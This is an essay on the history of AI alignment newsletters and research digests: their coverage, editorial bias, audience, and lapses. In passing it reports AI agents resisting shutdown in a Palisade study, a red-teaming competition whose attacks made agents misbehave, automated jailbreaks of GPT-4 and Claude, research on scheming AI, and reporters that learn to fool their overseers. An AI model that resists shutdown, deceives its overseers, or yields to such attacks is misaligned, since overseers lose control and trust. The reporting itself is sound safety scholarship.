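Twice as many people were opening the newsletter, but roughly the same number were going on to the original papers. Shah wasn't worried by the falling rates. He wrote that some readers always lose interest, and that by 2021 he was covering fewer items and explaining them more fully, so people had less reason to click. A lower click rate is what one would expect if the longer summaries were working as he intended, but it also means that more people were relying on his account of a paper without checking it.

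Shah did little to advertise the newsletter. Its largest jumps in the first year were 139 new subscribers after the initial announcement and 112 after Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted about his favourite newsletters. In a normal week it gained between 0 and 25. By 2022 it had more than 2,600 subscribers, so growth had slowed.

Shah had trouble working out who the newsletter's 889 subscribers were. He thought that safety, strategy and policy researchers would account for only 100 to 200 of them, even if most of those researchers had subscribed. He picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, two were AI researchers sympathetic to it, three were students, three were interested in AI and existential risk, and two were involved with AI startups. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential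 risk, and he couldn't easily find the other five. He had met eight of the 25, and he found it very hard to see why anyone he didn't already know had subscribed.

A sample of 25 is too small for precise estimates, but it supports Shah's impression that most readers were outside the field. To explain this, one commenter used a survey of effective altruists to estimate that about 1,000 of them were considering a career in AI safety, close to the number of subscribers. Shah found this roughly plausible, though he would have guessed 100 to 200.

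Shah was surprised that outsiders got anything from the newsletter, because he wrote for specialists and left much of their jargon unexplained. His possible reasons for its appeal included that readers only felt they understood it, or that they liked belonging to an elite group that could follow the jargon. A second-year college student replied that the elite-group explanation "might be me at this point!" The student was looking up whatever was unclear and planned to study the summaries properly over the summer.

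### From one writer to a team and back

In September 2018, Richard Ngo volunteered to write summaries. Dan Hendrycks, who later founded the ML Safety Newsletter, joined soon after to cover robustness and uncertainty. To accommodate them, Shah only had to add a column for the summariser's name to the spreadsheet and change a few lines of code. Another volunteer, Xiaohu Zhu, translated the newsletter into Mandarin, and Shah hoped the translation would reach AI researchers in China.

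The amount of work worth covering grew faster than the team, especially after the Alignment Forum launched. In the 2019 retrospective, Shah considered paying summarisers, taking summaries from the public and writing a guide for new contributors, but decided against all three. He preferred to summarise a smaller share of the work and keep adding links without summaries to the spreadsheet. When a commenter on the EA Forum suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, Shah replied that it would then double in length and that people already didn't read all of it.

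Shah changed his mind within months. In the summer of 2019 he managed an issue only every two weeks, and on 21 August he published a call for contributors, telling applicants that they would probably be responsible for making the newsletter weekly again. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced on 28 September that the newsletter now had eight active summarisers, a formal application process and common standards, and that everyone who helped could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt took over as publisher.

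The plan worked for a while. Shah got back to a weekly schedule, spent less time on each issue, and found the new people easier to train than he expected. But most of them effectively left after writing a fair number of good summaries. By April 2021, nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but over half had stopped and the others wrote only occasionally, so he was again writing most of the newsletter. Arndt still helped with publishing, as did Sawyer Bernath of BERI.

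Shah regarded this as a choice. He had always expected to have to recruit new people from time to time, and he stopped because he now wanted a newsletter about his own views. That explanation is reasonable, but the choice left the newsletter with nine possible contributors and one regular writer, and it depended on Shah's time and enthusiasm as much as it had in 2018.

### What Shah chose to cover

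In 2021 Shah divided his summaries into "advertisements" and "explanations". An advertisement states the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also teaches the main insights, with examples and definitions, so that readers don't need to read the paper. He had moved towards explanations over time, and sometimes gave a whole issue to one subject, such as biological anchors or Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment.

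In 2019 he worried that there would soon be too much to summarise. By 2021 there was more alignment research than ever, but he was summarising fewer articles per issue. He said he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, and now chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of the field. At the time of the first retrospective, he had worked in AI safety for a year and a half and his views had changed wildly every couple of months, but they settled soon afterwards. He thought other researchers would probably choose quite a different set of articles, particularly from academic work.

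After this change in the selection rule, Shah told readers that the newsletter was no longer as good a source for an overview of the field, though he still thought it was pretty good. He also warned them not to treat it as an evaluation of anyone's work. Besides preferring articles that fitted his views, he chose ones with ideas that other researchers would benefit from learning, so a small improvement in a known technique such as learning from human feedback might be very important for the world and still not be worth including. Larks was trying to judge whether research was valuable, so it is reasonable that the two series sometimes differed in what they covered.

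In a survey that Shah ran with the second retrospective, a couple of people asked him to clarify his editorial policy, and about a month later he devoted issue #149 to it. In the comments, he was still thinking about how much space to give each topic. He said he would write another long summary of biological anchors, but perhaps a shorter one for infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Larks had left out of his last two reviews. A reader suggested that he list the papers he wasn't going to get to and publish any good summaries that people sent in. Shah thought this might be worth trying, although it resembled an idea he had rejected in 2019. By the last issue he was writing all the research summaries himself.

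Two of the gaps dated from the beginning. Shah often left out good work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason, because he found it hard to understand. He also had no summaries of work from before 2018. He did cover agent foundations later, devoting issues to Cartesian frames (#127) and to finite factored sets, a related theory of causes and time (#163). But readers can't easily notice this kind of omission. Issue #94, for example, has only one link under its agent foundations heading, to a post by Jessica Taylor, and readers can't tell whether Shah thought the post was unimportant or couldn't judge it. He recommended that readers who wanted another perspective take the most interesting papers from Larks's review and look up their summaries in the spreadsheet.

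A weekly newsletter also makes it hard to see how a field is changing. After the first retrospective, one reader asked for a quarterly or yearly summary of the most important papers and trends, and wanted to see whether Shah still rated the same papers highly later on. Shah thought he could write something like that every 25 issues. His *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which he presented to subscribers in issue #84, covers the public alignment work of 2019 and some from 2018 in about 10,600 words, including a summary of about 1,600. *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk by Shah, also surveys two years of conceptual progress.

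Shah wrote that the review barely touched on interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy, because he hadn't been following them. Hendrycks had joined the newsletter to cover two of those subjects, uncertainty and robustness, so the review, which Shah wrote alone, was narrower than the newsletter.

### One source for a whole field

Shah thought the newsletter could do harm by causing an information cascade, in which people believe something mainly because others do. He assumed in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter. If he put a mistaken belief in it, many researchers might pick it up, notice that their colleagues agreed, and count the agreement as further evidence. They would then be much too confident, since they had all got the belief from him.

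He wasn't very worried. He argued that the newsletter contained so much that some readers would forget any given idea, so no single idea was likely to spread widely unless it was big and he repeated it often. His best example was his general opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the main danger is a superintelligent system that single-mindedly pursues the wrong goal. He had made his disagreement clear for a year, but that picture still seemed common among researchers. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a whole way of thinking just because their colleagues had, although they might give it too much weight.

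A commenter said that readers could see the opinions were Shah's and not the papers' authors', which should prevent uncritical agreement. Shah replied that the same is true of journalism, and people still believe journalists uncritically. He was mainly concerned about researchers reading about areas other than their own. He agreed that people in this community were unusually alert to cascades, and gave this as his main reason for not worrying more. The commenter also suggested that two contributors write separate opinions on the same paper. This seems the best remedy anyone proposed, but it would have doubled the work on that paper, and Shah was already short of help.

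Shah's reply was fairly good in 2019 but weaker by 2021. His argument from volume depended on the newsletter having many short items, and he had since moved to fewer, longer ones. He had also said in 2019 that he reduced the risk by giving space to views he disagreed with, but by 2021 he was choosing articles partly because they fitted his views. The survival of the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture doesn't settle much either, since it might have been more popular without the newsletter, and nobody measured this.

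The newsletter's omissions were probably a bigger risk than any mistaken beliefs it spread. Readers can disagree with an opinion and follow the link to the paper, but it is much harder for them to object to an omission. If a large part of the field used one newsletter to find new work, many researchers could ignore the same papers without anyone having argued that the papers were bad. How serious this was depends on how many researchers relied on Shah, and he didn't really know. If few did, the risk was small, but so was the main benefit he hoped for.

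### Doubts about its value

Shah thought the newsletter could tell researchers about areas outside their own, help newcomers learn without a mentor, and improve the reputation of AI safety, CHAI and Shah himself. He considered the first benefit the most important and the most uncertain. He was fairly confident only about the benefits to reputation, and said that these alone would not have justified his time.

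Shah emailed every issue and posted it to LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter, but apart from one colleague at CHAI, someone commented on the content only about once every three or four weeks. He wondered whether people were using the newsletter only as a list of links. They might also have been silent because they agreed with him, but then he wasn't sure they were learning much. One reader suggested that few people would see a comment on a newsletter post, and that readers had less to correct because Shah avoided strong criticism.

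Researchers thanked Shah often enough to convince him that they got something from the newsletter. One commenter had no idea how they would find new papers and posts without it. In 2019, Shah's best guess was that the newsletter was worthwhile, but he thought there was a real chance he would change his mind if he understood what people used it for. He wrote in 2021 that he was no more certain. A 2022 survey on alignment resources provided some outside evidence.

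### The hiatus and the last issue

When Shah started the newsletter, he privately committed to writing it for at least six months. By 2019 he had replaced this with a rolling three-month commitment, meaning that if he decided to stop, he would keep writing for three more months while he worked out what should happen to the newsletter. He believed it was bad for a project to proceed in "fits and starts" that followed its author's motivation, but he was willing to let a weekly issue slip if he ran out of time.

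By April 2021 he had published 145 issues, when a weekly schedule would have produced 157. He had fallen behind because he published fortnightly in the summer of 2019. He slowed down much more after April 2021, publishing only 28 issues in the next 67 weeks, partly because he took a break of several months after issue #171.

In #172, he explained that he had taken a break because he had been very busy and was "also a bit tired of writing it." He intended to start again but couldn't promise to publish weekly. The issue had no research summaries, only a survey, a prize, a bounty and a long list of job advertisements, which he included because their deadlines hadn't yet passed.

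Issue #173, in July 2022, returned to the usual format, with long summaries of Gopher, Chinchilla and other work from DeepMind, where Shah now worked. He also corrected an impression that #165 might have left. That issue had covered TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which larger models repeated more misconceptions, but he now reported with surprise that larger Gopher models did better on it. He could link the two results because his script connected new summaries to old ones.

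Robert Miles recorded an audio version, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, whose listing has 100 episodes and ends with #173, dated 21 July 2022. Shah published no more issues and wrote no farewell, although he had told subscribers in #172 that he meant to continue.

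## The ML Safety Newsletter since 2021

Unlike Larks and Shah, Dan Hendrycks wanted to reach machine-learning researchers in general. In the first issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, he said it would cover "empirical safety research" and be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". He planned to publish it monthly, as part of a larger community-building effort.

To make alignment research palatable, Hendrycks described it in his readers' own vocabulary of benchmarks, accuracy scores and parameter counts. People on the forums had argued for years about how a system could learn human values from inconsistent humans. In *MLSN #3: NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup*, Hendrycks presented this problem as a missing benchmark. The paper he summarised simulated teachers who train a system by choosing between its behaviours. Some of the teachers skip questions, some make random mistakes,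 and some pay too much attention to how a demonstration ends. A reinforcement-learning researcher could understand the problem and start working on it without reading any philosophy.

### What counted as safety

Hendrycks divided the first issue into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, which he later renamed systemic safety. The website *ML Safety* divides the same categories into smaller topics. Robustness covers deliberate attacks and rare events. Monitoring includes detecting anomalies, examining models' internal workings, and finding trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted. Alignment includes honesty, aversion to power and learning values.

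This selection rule let in a lot of work that neither Larks nor Shah would have put first. The lead paper in the first issue gave a Vision Transformer, a common type of image model, an extra, simplified encoding of each picture. The model was trained on the standard ImageNet collection, and its accuracy at classifying cartoons, origami and paintings of the same objects rose from 33.0% to 44.8%. Under Hendrycks's scheme, this is safety research because a system that fails on unfamiliar inputs is dangerous whatever its goals are.

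The rule also kept out most of the theory that alignment researchers discussed on the forums. In January 2024 Hendrycks, who posts as Dan H, argued that security topics such as adversarial attacks had been a better bet for reducing existential risk than decision theory, natural abstractions or infra-Bayesianism. He reasoned that larger models get better at understanding what people want without special effort, but don't become extremely reliable. This is disputable, since a system may understand what people want and still not act on it, but his view explains why the newsletter hardly covered agent foundations for years.

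The ML Safety Newsletter's categories were never very stable. It listed TruthfulQA under monitoring, but issue #7 put a paper on a "lie detector" for language models under alignment. The detector looks for a direction in a model's internal representation along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Both papers are about honesty, so anyone searching the archive for that subject has to look under both headings.

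### An early issue and a recent one

Issue #1 covers 15 papers. Hendrycks summarised three, in fewer than 100 words each, and gave the other 12 one line apiece. Several of the papers were submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, so readers heard about them before the referees had decided whether to accept them. He finished with a funding call from the US National Science Foundation.

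He gave few opinions. He admitted that nobody was sure why the Vision Transformer method worked so well, and he said that researchers would need to find ways to make language models truthful, but he didn't criticise any of the papers. The one-line entries describe papers without giving their titles, for example "Certifying robustness to adversarial patches". This is enough for browsing new work, but a reader who searches for a paper by its title will find only the three he summarised.

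By issue #16, *Prophet Arena*, in autumn 2025, the format was very different. The issue covers four pieces of work under three headings, without categories or a list of other papers. Each item is more than 200 words long, opens with a one-sentence summary and includes a section called "Why This Matters".

The item on Prophet Arena, a benchmark from a University of Chicago laboratory and the prediction market Kalshi, shows the risk of one-sentence summaries. Its summary is that leading language models forecast world events about as accurately as prediction markets do. According to the text below the summary, most models beat the average human forecaster on Kalshi, both on profit and on how well their probabilities matched events, but all did worse than the best humans. Someone who read only the summary would miss this comparison with human forecasters.

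The second item is better. It describes two projects, by O'Brien and colleagues and by Anthropic, that removed dangerous material from the text used to train a model. O'Brien's team found that a filtered model kept its general abilities and was much harder to retrain for harmful purposes. The summary includes the caveats that the models were small and that filtering doesn't help if an attacker gives the model the missing information while using it.

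The last item covers a public competition in which thousands of people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to misbehave. The researchers kept the 4,700 most broadly effective attacks as a benchmark. With one attack per goal from this set, models carried out between 20% and 70% of the harmful behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten, most models carried out nearly all of them. The newsletter concludes that the models "cannot be trusted without additional layers of defense". This seems fair for a system facing determined attackers, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary attempt would work, because the attacks were chosen for their success.

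Like Shah's, the newsletter had moved from advertising many papers to explaining a few. The new section gave its writers more room for judgement, though they mostly used it to argue that the work was important.

The exception is issue #15, where the Center for AI Safety covered a paper by the UK AI Security Institute criticising research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own. The Institute objected to anecdotes, missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretations, including by secondary sources. The Center replied that describing models as "thinking" is often clearer than the alternatives, and that not all of the Institute's arguments were fair, without saying which were unfair. The newsletter is itself a secondary source, and just before this it had reported, without giving a figure, that most of the agents in a Palisade Research study tried to prevent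 their own shutdown in a "non-negligible" number of trials.

### The issue record

Hendrycks had dropped the word "monthly" from the newsletter's introduction by the third issue. The dates of #14 to #16 in the table are approximate because they come from the rough ages listed on Reletter.

| Issue | Date | Time since the previous issue |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | October 2021 | |
| #2 to #10 | #10 on 13 September 2023 | 2.6 months on average |
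| #11 to #14 | #14 in the first half of 2025 | 4 to 5 months on average |
| #15 | about August or September 2025 | about 3 months |
| #16 | about September or October 2025 | about 1 month |
| #17 | 19 November 2025 | about 2 months |
| #18 | 20 January 2026 | 62 days |
| #19 | 12 March 2026 | 51 days |
| None found by December 2026 | | nearly 9 months so far |

Hendrycks's newsletter had reached its tenth issue by September 2023, when a monthly newsletter would have reached its 24th. It then slowed to about half its earlier pace, recovered during 2025, and was most regular just before issues stopped appearing.

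The break was much longer on the EA Forum. The Center for AI Safety posted #10 there, but neither its list of posts nor Hendrycks's shows another issue on the forum before the end of January 2025, more than 16 months later. The numbering shows that issues #11 to #13 came out after #10, so part of the gap was only in cross-posting.

The authorship changed gradually. Hendrycks wrote "I am writing" in the first and third issues. By #8, the newsletter was attributed to the Center for AI Safety, with no individual named in that sentence. Alice Blair, who writes about AI safety and security, later took over at least part of the work. As of June 2026, her LessWrong profile included the sentence "I write the ML Safety Newsletter" and listed #17, #18 and #19 among her posts. Reletter lists her and Hendrycks as the authors. It isn't clear when she started or how much Hendrycks still contributed by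 then.

### A second newsletter for general readers

In April 2023 the Center for AI Safety launched its general newsletter, the *AI Safety Newsletter*, which it published weekly that spring. Issue #9 of the ML Safety Newsletter introduced it to researchers as a more frequent publication for a broader audience that went beyond technical papers. The *AI Safety Newsletter* covered Senate hearings, company announcements, new laws and the occasional research result.

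The general newsletter found many more readers than a technical newsletter is likely to get. The Center for AI Safety reported over 7,500 subscribers across both newsletters in its review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023). A year later, in *AISN #45* (2024), it said that the general newsletter alone had tripled to more than 24,000, about nine times the highest figure for Shah's newsletter. The Center didn't mention the ML Safety Newsletter in the 2024 review.

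It would be natural to suspect that the general newsletter grew at the technical one's expense. Issue counts allow a rough test.

| Period | ML Safety Newsletter | AI Safety Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to March 2023 | 8 | 0 |
| April to mid-September 2023 | 2 | 21 |
| Mid-September 2023 to December 2024 | at most 3 | 24 |
| 2025 | at least 4 | 22 |
| January to 24 November 2026 | 2 | 19 |

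The launch of the general newsletter in April 2023 does not seem to have drawn effort away from the technical one, which published eight issues in the 18 months before the launch and two in the five and a half months after it, close to the same rate. The technical newsletter slowed after September 2023, but by then the general newsletter was slowing too, from 28 issues in less than nine months of 2023 to 17 in all of 2024. In 2025 both newsletters published more often.

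The counts for those years fit a shortage of time for both newsletters better than a move from one to the other. The Center was busy in 2024 releasing several benchmarks and a textbook, and its sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

The case that work shifted from the technical newsletter to the general one is stronger in 2026. The technical newsletter has no known issue after March, while the Center for AI Safety published the general one exactly every two weeks from 21 July to 24 November. Blair shares the byline on two of those issues, #77 and #79. But she had been posting issues of the general newsletter on LessWrong since October 2025, when she was also working on the technical one, so the byline doesn't show that she changed jobs. Issue counts are also a poor measure of work, because a summary of four papers may take longer to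 prepare than a news digest of the same length. The cause of the gap in the technical newsletter is not documented.

### What the Center's backing changed

An organisation's main advantage is that it can replace a writer. On the EA Forum, the Center for AI Safety credits the first issue of the general newsletter to one person, Akash, and the second to four, including Hendrycks. Aidan O'Gara is credited on most issues for the next year, often with Corin Katzke. By 2026 Laura Hiscott was the first-named author. Counting the writers listed on Reletter, at least ten people besides Hendrycks have worked on the newsletter. The bylines don't show who was on salary, but the newsletter continued through each change of writer and kept its numbering. Larks's reviews and Shah's newsletter never had to do this.

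The Center also backed the ML Safety Newsletter, which has nevertheless gone quiet. An organisation can keep a series going, but it also has other work for its staff. The general newsletter directly serves the Center's public advocacy, reaches far more people, and had several writers at once. The technical one was written by Hendrycks, who also ran the Center, and later by Blair. Relying on so few writers made it nearly as likely to lapse as a series with no institution behind it.

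The Center's backing also gives the writers a reason to favour their employer's research. Readers can check for this by comparing the papers the Center claims in its annual reviews of its own work with the topics announced at the top of earlier issues and the works covered in later ones.

| Issue | Works or topics counted | The Center's own |
|---|---|---|
| #9 | 6 | 2 |
| #10 | 7 | 2, perhaps 3 |
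| #15 | 4 | 0 |
| #16 | 4 | 0 |
| #19 | 4 | 1 |

That makes five of 25, or six if a paper on unforeseen adversaries in #10 is the one on "unrestricted adversarial attacks" that the Center mentions in its 2023 review. I wouldn't read much into the exact share of such a small sample, but a fifth is high for one nonprofit in a field this size. The quality of the work explains some of it. The lead item in #10, a Center for AI Safety method for automatically breaking the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude and other models, was important enough for the New York Times to cover.

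Two other cases are harder to explain by quality alone. The newsletter was supposed to cover empirical research, but #9 included an argument that natural selection may favour AIs over humans, and #10 an overview of catastrophic risks. The Center classifies both as conceptual work. Larks and Shah could easily have included them, but an outsider's essay would have been a less obvious choice under Hendrycks's stated rule.

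The favouritism, if it is that, seems to have weakened by 2025, since neither #15 nor #16 features the Center's research. Issue #16 still makes a smaller omission by not mentioning that the Center developed WMDP, the benchmark that both projects on filtering training data used to measure dangerous knowledge.

In the general newsletter, the Center for AI Safety is open about covering its own papers but less critical of them than of other work. Issue #74, from June 2026, has one item on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI and another on a paper by the Center, which argues that the fear of AI systems betraying their owners could discourage reckless use. The first item covers critics' view that the Pope dodged hard questions, complaints about his invitation to an Anthropic co-founder, and the possibility that AI wrote parts of the text. The second summarizes the paper's argument point by point,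 links to an earlier paper by the Center, and recommends reading the whole paper. It raises no objections, although an obvious one is that the same fear might lead governments to rush to build systems they can trust.

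## What happened after two of the series stopped

Larks's last review covered work up to 30 November 2021, and the first shallow review came out in November 2023. In the two years between, none of the four series surveyed the whole field. Shah's summaries stopped partway through that period. The audio edition of his second-to-last issue, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), came out on 5 July 2022, and #173 followed on 21 July, but the newsletter had effectively stopped months earlier, when Shah began his long break.

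The ML Safety Newsletter kept going, but it came out every two or three months and mostly covered experiments. People working on alignment theory had lost both of the series that sometimes covered their work.

Apart Research's weekly newsletter, which started during the gap, gives a good idea of what Larks and Shah would have had to deal with. In April 2023 alone, Apart discussed all of the following work:

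- October 2022: Li and colleagues trained a network to make legal moves in the board game Othello. The network kept track of the board, but apparently in a form that simple linear methods couldn't read. In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda showed that such methods do work if one reinterprets what the network is tracking.
- March 2023: Yonadav Shavit proposed that chip makers install firmware to log a network's weights, the numbers it learns, during training. Inspectors could check the logs for forbidden training runs, and governments would monitor the supply of chips to make sure that they all had the firmware.
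- April 2023: Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark with more than half a million scenarios from text-based games. Agents that had learned only to maximise their reward behaved less ethically than agents that acted at random.
- April 2023: Wolf and colleagues argued mathematically that if a language model has any chance of behaving badly, however small, some prompt will bring the behaviour out. The better aligned the model is, the longer the prompt has to be.

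Nanda soon revised a conclusion of the 2022 Othello paper, so anyone who read only that paper missed the change. Shah had been good at catching such revisions because his script linked new summaries to old ones.

### Stopgaps in 2022 and 2023

Within weeks of the last newsletter, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) tried to describe the whole field in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. Larsen, who wrote about 85% of it, was in SERI MATS, a research training programme, that summer. The two complained that no good source explained who was doing what and why. They spent about 75 hours writing theirs, about as long as Shah spent on five issues of the newsletter.

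Their summary table has 24 rows, mostly for organisations and academic labs, and lists the problem each works on, its approach and its rough size. Six of the 24 started or announced themselves between February and August 2022, too late for Larks to cover. They include Conjecture, a company of about 20 people working on interpretability and on automating alignment research. Shah had advertised jobs at two of the others, the Fund for Alignment Research and Encultured AI, in #172, but wrote only a sentence or two about each.

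Larsen and Lifland's short entry on the Alignment Research Center explains the Center's work on getting an AI system to report what it actually believes. Suppose one model, the predictor, forecasts what will happen in the world, and another, the reporter, tells people what the predictor believes. The obvious way to train the reporter is on answers that people have marked as right or wrong, but the reporter can do well on those by working out what a person would think is true, which is simpler than reading the predictor's beliefs. It will then repeat people's mistakes.

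Larsen thought this was one of the most promising lines of work, but he wasn't sure that a solution exists even in theory. He also worried that developers who train a system until its reporter stops finding anything wrong may only be teaching the system to fool the reporter.

Larsen was blunter than Shah, who kept strong criticism out of his public issues. Larsen wrote that he would prefer Anthropic to publish less of its interpretability research, since it could also help people build more capable systems. Lifland added his own opinion where he disagreed or had different reasons. For example, Larsen had mixed feelings about research into how scientists should study alignment, while Lifland was more positive because he expected advanced AI to take longer to arrive. A reader had suggested to Shah that two people give separate opinions on the same paper, and Larsen and Lifland did roughly that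 for whole research programmes.

Larsen and Lifland's post had obvious limits as a replacement for Larks's reviews. They weren't very familiar with academic alignment research and included only a few academics. Larsen admitted that he hadn't read all of one series of posts he was summarising. The post gave donors headcounts but no budgets or reserves. They expected to get some things wrong and counted on readers to correct them, and people from the Center for AI Safety and the Center on Long-Term Risk soon did. But it was a single post, and several of the groups it covered were only months old.

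Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* was already out when Larsen and Lifland wrote their overview, so he can't have meant it as a response to the newsletter's end. It sorts research by researchers' reasons for doing it. Some try to prevent a particular disaster, and others test parts of a plan for building safe AI. Still others try to clear up confused concepts, recruit more researchers, or do work that should help in many possible futures, such as interpretability. Nanda had found the field confusing during the months he spent trying to get into it, and his draft would help a newcomer who can't see why decision theory and training language models to summarise text belong to the same subject.

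Nanda didn't report news or judge a year's output. He relied on Shah for some of the background, and his link for Paul Christiano's breakdown of the alignment problem leads to an issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*. He spent about 20 hours on the draft and showed it to about 20 people. The draft's status line now reads "Partially published, the rest abandoned, extremely out of date".

Apart came closest to replacing Shah's weekly news. It began with four-to-six-minute videos, added a podcast and an email in October 2022, and had reached issue #28 by late April 2023. A typical issue covered a few papers in a paragraph or two each, then shorter items, then courses, jobs and competitions. Apart's writers explained clearly what researchers had done but seldom gave a reason to doubt their findings.

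They could also overstate a result. At the top of #28, Apart told readers that models like GPT-4 "seem impervious to full alignment attempts". Wolf's argument does imply that some harmful prompt always exists, but as Apart explained a few lines later, aligning the model better makes that prompt longer. If it is long enough, few people will ever find it. Shah would probably have discussed this in a separate opinion.

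Quintin Pope and Zoe Williams also did part of this work. Pope posted roundups of alignment papers on LessWrong in 2022, and Williams wrote weekly summaries of posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum still lists her summary for 21 to 27 August 2022, a month after Shah's last issue.

Another newsletter, *Future Matters*, stopped during the gap. It covered existential risk and longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters a great deal morally. In issue #8, on 21 March 2023, its writers, Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini, marked its first anniversary, announced a pause, and promised to share their thoughts about its future soon. In September 2025 their archive still ended with #8, so their readers, like Shah's, were left waiting for an issue that didn't come. Alignment researchers lost less from this than from Shah's silence, because *Future Matters* covered a much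 wider range of subjects.

### Digests in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 several new digests had appeared, mostly covering individual papers. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, writes *AI Safety Papers*. According to his description on Reletter, it covers new arXiv papers "~weekly", but he published only 12 issues in the 18 weeks from 25 April to 29 August 2025. He had published 62 issues by the spring of 2026.

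Dotiwalla names two or three papers in each issue's title and several more in the line below, and he keeps a full list elsewhere. His issues cover more than his description suggests, including Anthropic's report on how criminals misuse its models and the system card, or safety documentation, for its Mythos model. He doesn't explain in the description how he chooses what to include.

Johannes Gasteiger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly selection of machine-learning papers. In *Paper Highlights November 24* (2024), he said that he leaves out posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum because he is writing for people who already follow those forums and might miss research published elsewhere. He picks a paper of the month and a handful of highlights, and gives the main result of each in a sentence.

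These sentences are more useful than a bare title. *Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), for example, uses one to describe a study in which training data that discussed AI made a model more misaligned, and adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI cut its misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Gasteiger (2025) calls the papers his favourites and the opinions his own. His employer produces a lot of the research in this area, so his choices warrant the same caution as Shah's and Dotiwalla's.

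The Guardrail has published a weekly top ten since January 2026. In the eleven weeks from 12 January to 29 March, its writers reported reviewing 9,716 papers, an average of 883 a week, and chose 110 of them. They don't explain in the weekly announcements how they review so many.

| Digest | Writer | Frequency | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Papers | Dotiwalla, Google DeepMind | Roughly weekly, with gaps | New papers, mostly from arXiv |
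| AI Safety at the Frontier | Gasteiger, Anthropic | Monthly | His favourite machine-learning papers, but no forum posts |
| The Guardrail | Unknown | Weekly | Ten papers out of 664 to 1,352 |
| Alignment Research Feed | Unknown | Continuous | Papers, posts, podcasts and other newsletters |

None of the people behind these four digests mentions using language models in the descriptions above. The Guardrail's writers probably use some kind of software, though, unless "reviewed" means a glance at the title. Shah needed about five minutes to decide whether a piece belonged in his newsletter. At that speed, screening 883 papers a week would take one person about 74 hours, before reading any of them properly.

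The comments on the chosen papers don't settle the question. In one Guardrail issue, the writers call EvoClaw a "crucial benchmark". It tests whether AI agents can maintain software as it changes. The writers report that agents do much worse at this than on isolated tasks, but they don't explain how the test relates to safety.

*Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes an earlier automatic sorter, a classifier trained to tell alignment papers from other AI papers so that the researchers could find relevant work too recent for their dataset. A classifier like this can solve Shah's problem of overlooking papers, but it can't show whether their claims are credible.

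The *Alignment Research Feed* summarizes each item in a sentence or two, and several of the items are themselves newsletters. Its summary of one issue of Import AI opens with the vague remark that AI developments "raise governance, oversight, and practical deployment considerations", then more specifically mentions proposed ways of measuring AI research and development. This helps a reader decide whether to open the issue, but leaves little room for detail because the newsletter is already a summary.

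### Did the lapses do any harm?

Several people complained at the time that the field lacked good or up-to-date guides. Larsen and Lifland said that there was no good guide to who was doing what. In October 2022, Apart's writers complained in their *Newsletter for Alignment Research* that some resources hadn't been kept up to date. A year later, Gavin Leech and his co-author introduced the first shallow review by saying that most existing maps of the field were too old to be useful.

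All of these people were introducing a replacement, so they had a reason to stress the need for one. None of them asked Larks or Shah to come back. Larsen and Lifland listed Larks's reviews among the earlier overviews but wanted an explanation of each group's reasoning, so their complaint wasn't really about the lapse.

In the LessWrong thread *What are the best non-LW places to read on alignment progress?*, one person recommended Shah's newsletter but admitted that they hadn't kept up with it. Someone replied that it seemed to have stopped. Others suggested podcasts and general machine-learning newsletters. The newsletter had ended so quietly that someone recommended it without noticing, which suggests that at least one admirer didn't depend on it.

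Votes on LessWrong, however, suggest that readers were glad to see someone doing the job. Pope's first roundup of 2022 has a score of 122, while eight of the nine *Alignment Newsletter* issues from #63 to #71 have scores of 21 or less. The exception, on Stuart Russell's book about AI, has 60. The comparison is rough, because scores on the site may have risen over the years for other reasons.

The more serious claim is that researchers wasted time on problems others had already solved. There doesn't seem to be any documented case of a researcher repeating work that an old issue of either series had summarised. A commenter who noticed such a case would point to the issue, but repeated work often goes unnoticed, particularly when the later researcher uses different words. The lack of documented cases therefore doesn't show that there were none.

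The closest thing to direct evidence is *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, which reports on a survey that opened on 22 March 2022 and received 22 responses. One researcher wanted help finding out whether "someone else already thought about the same thing but with different names for everything", and said this would probably save a lot of time. Another complained about the quality and quantity of the available information and wanted a searchable, curated collection.

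These answers are weak evidence that the lapse caused the problems respondents described. When the survey opened, Shah had published 171 issues and offered a searchable spreadsheet of every summary in them, but the researcher who worried about duplicated ideas still had that problem. A spreadsheet isn't much help to someone who doesn't know what name another person gave an idea. Not every respondent thought the literature was the main obstacle. One read only a few people on the Alignment Forum and doubted that tools for understanding large bodies of research would speed up alignment much.

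The field's growth is the biggest obstacle to measuring the effect of the lapses. The team that trained the classifier counted fewer than 20 alignment articles on the Alignment Forum and arXiv in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. Readers would have found it harder to keep up in 2022 even if Larks and Shah had still been writing.

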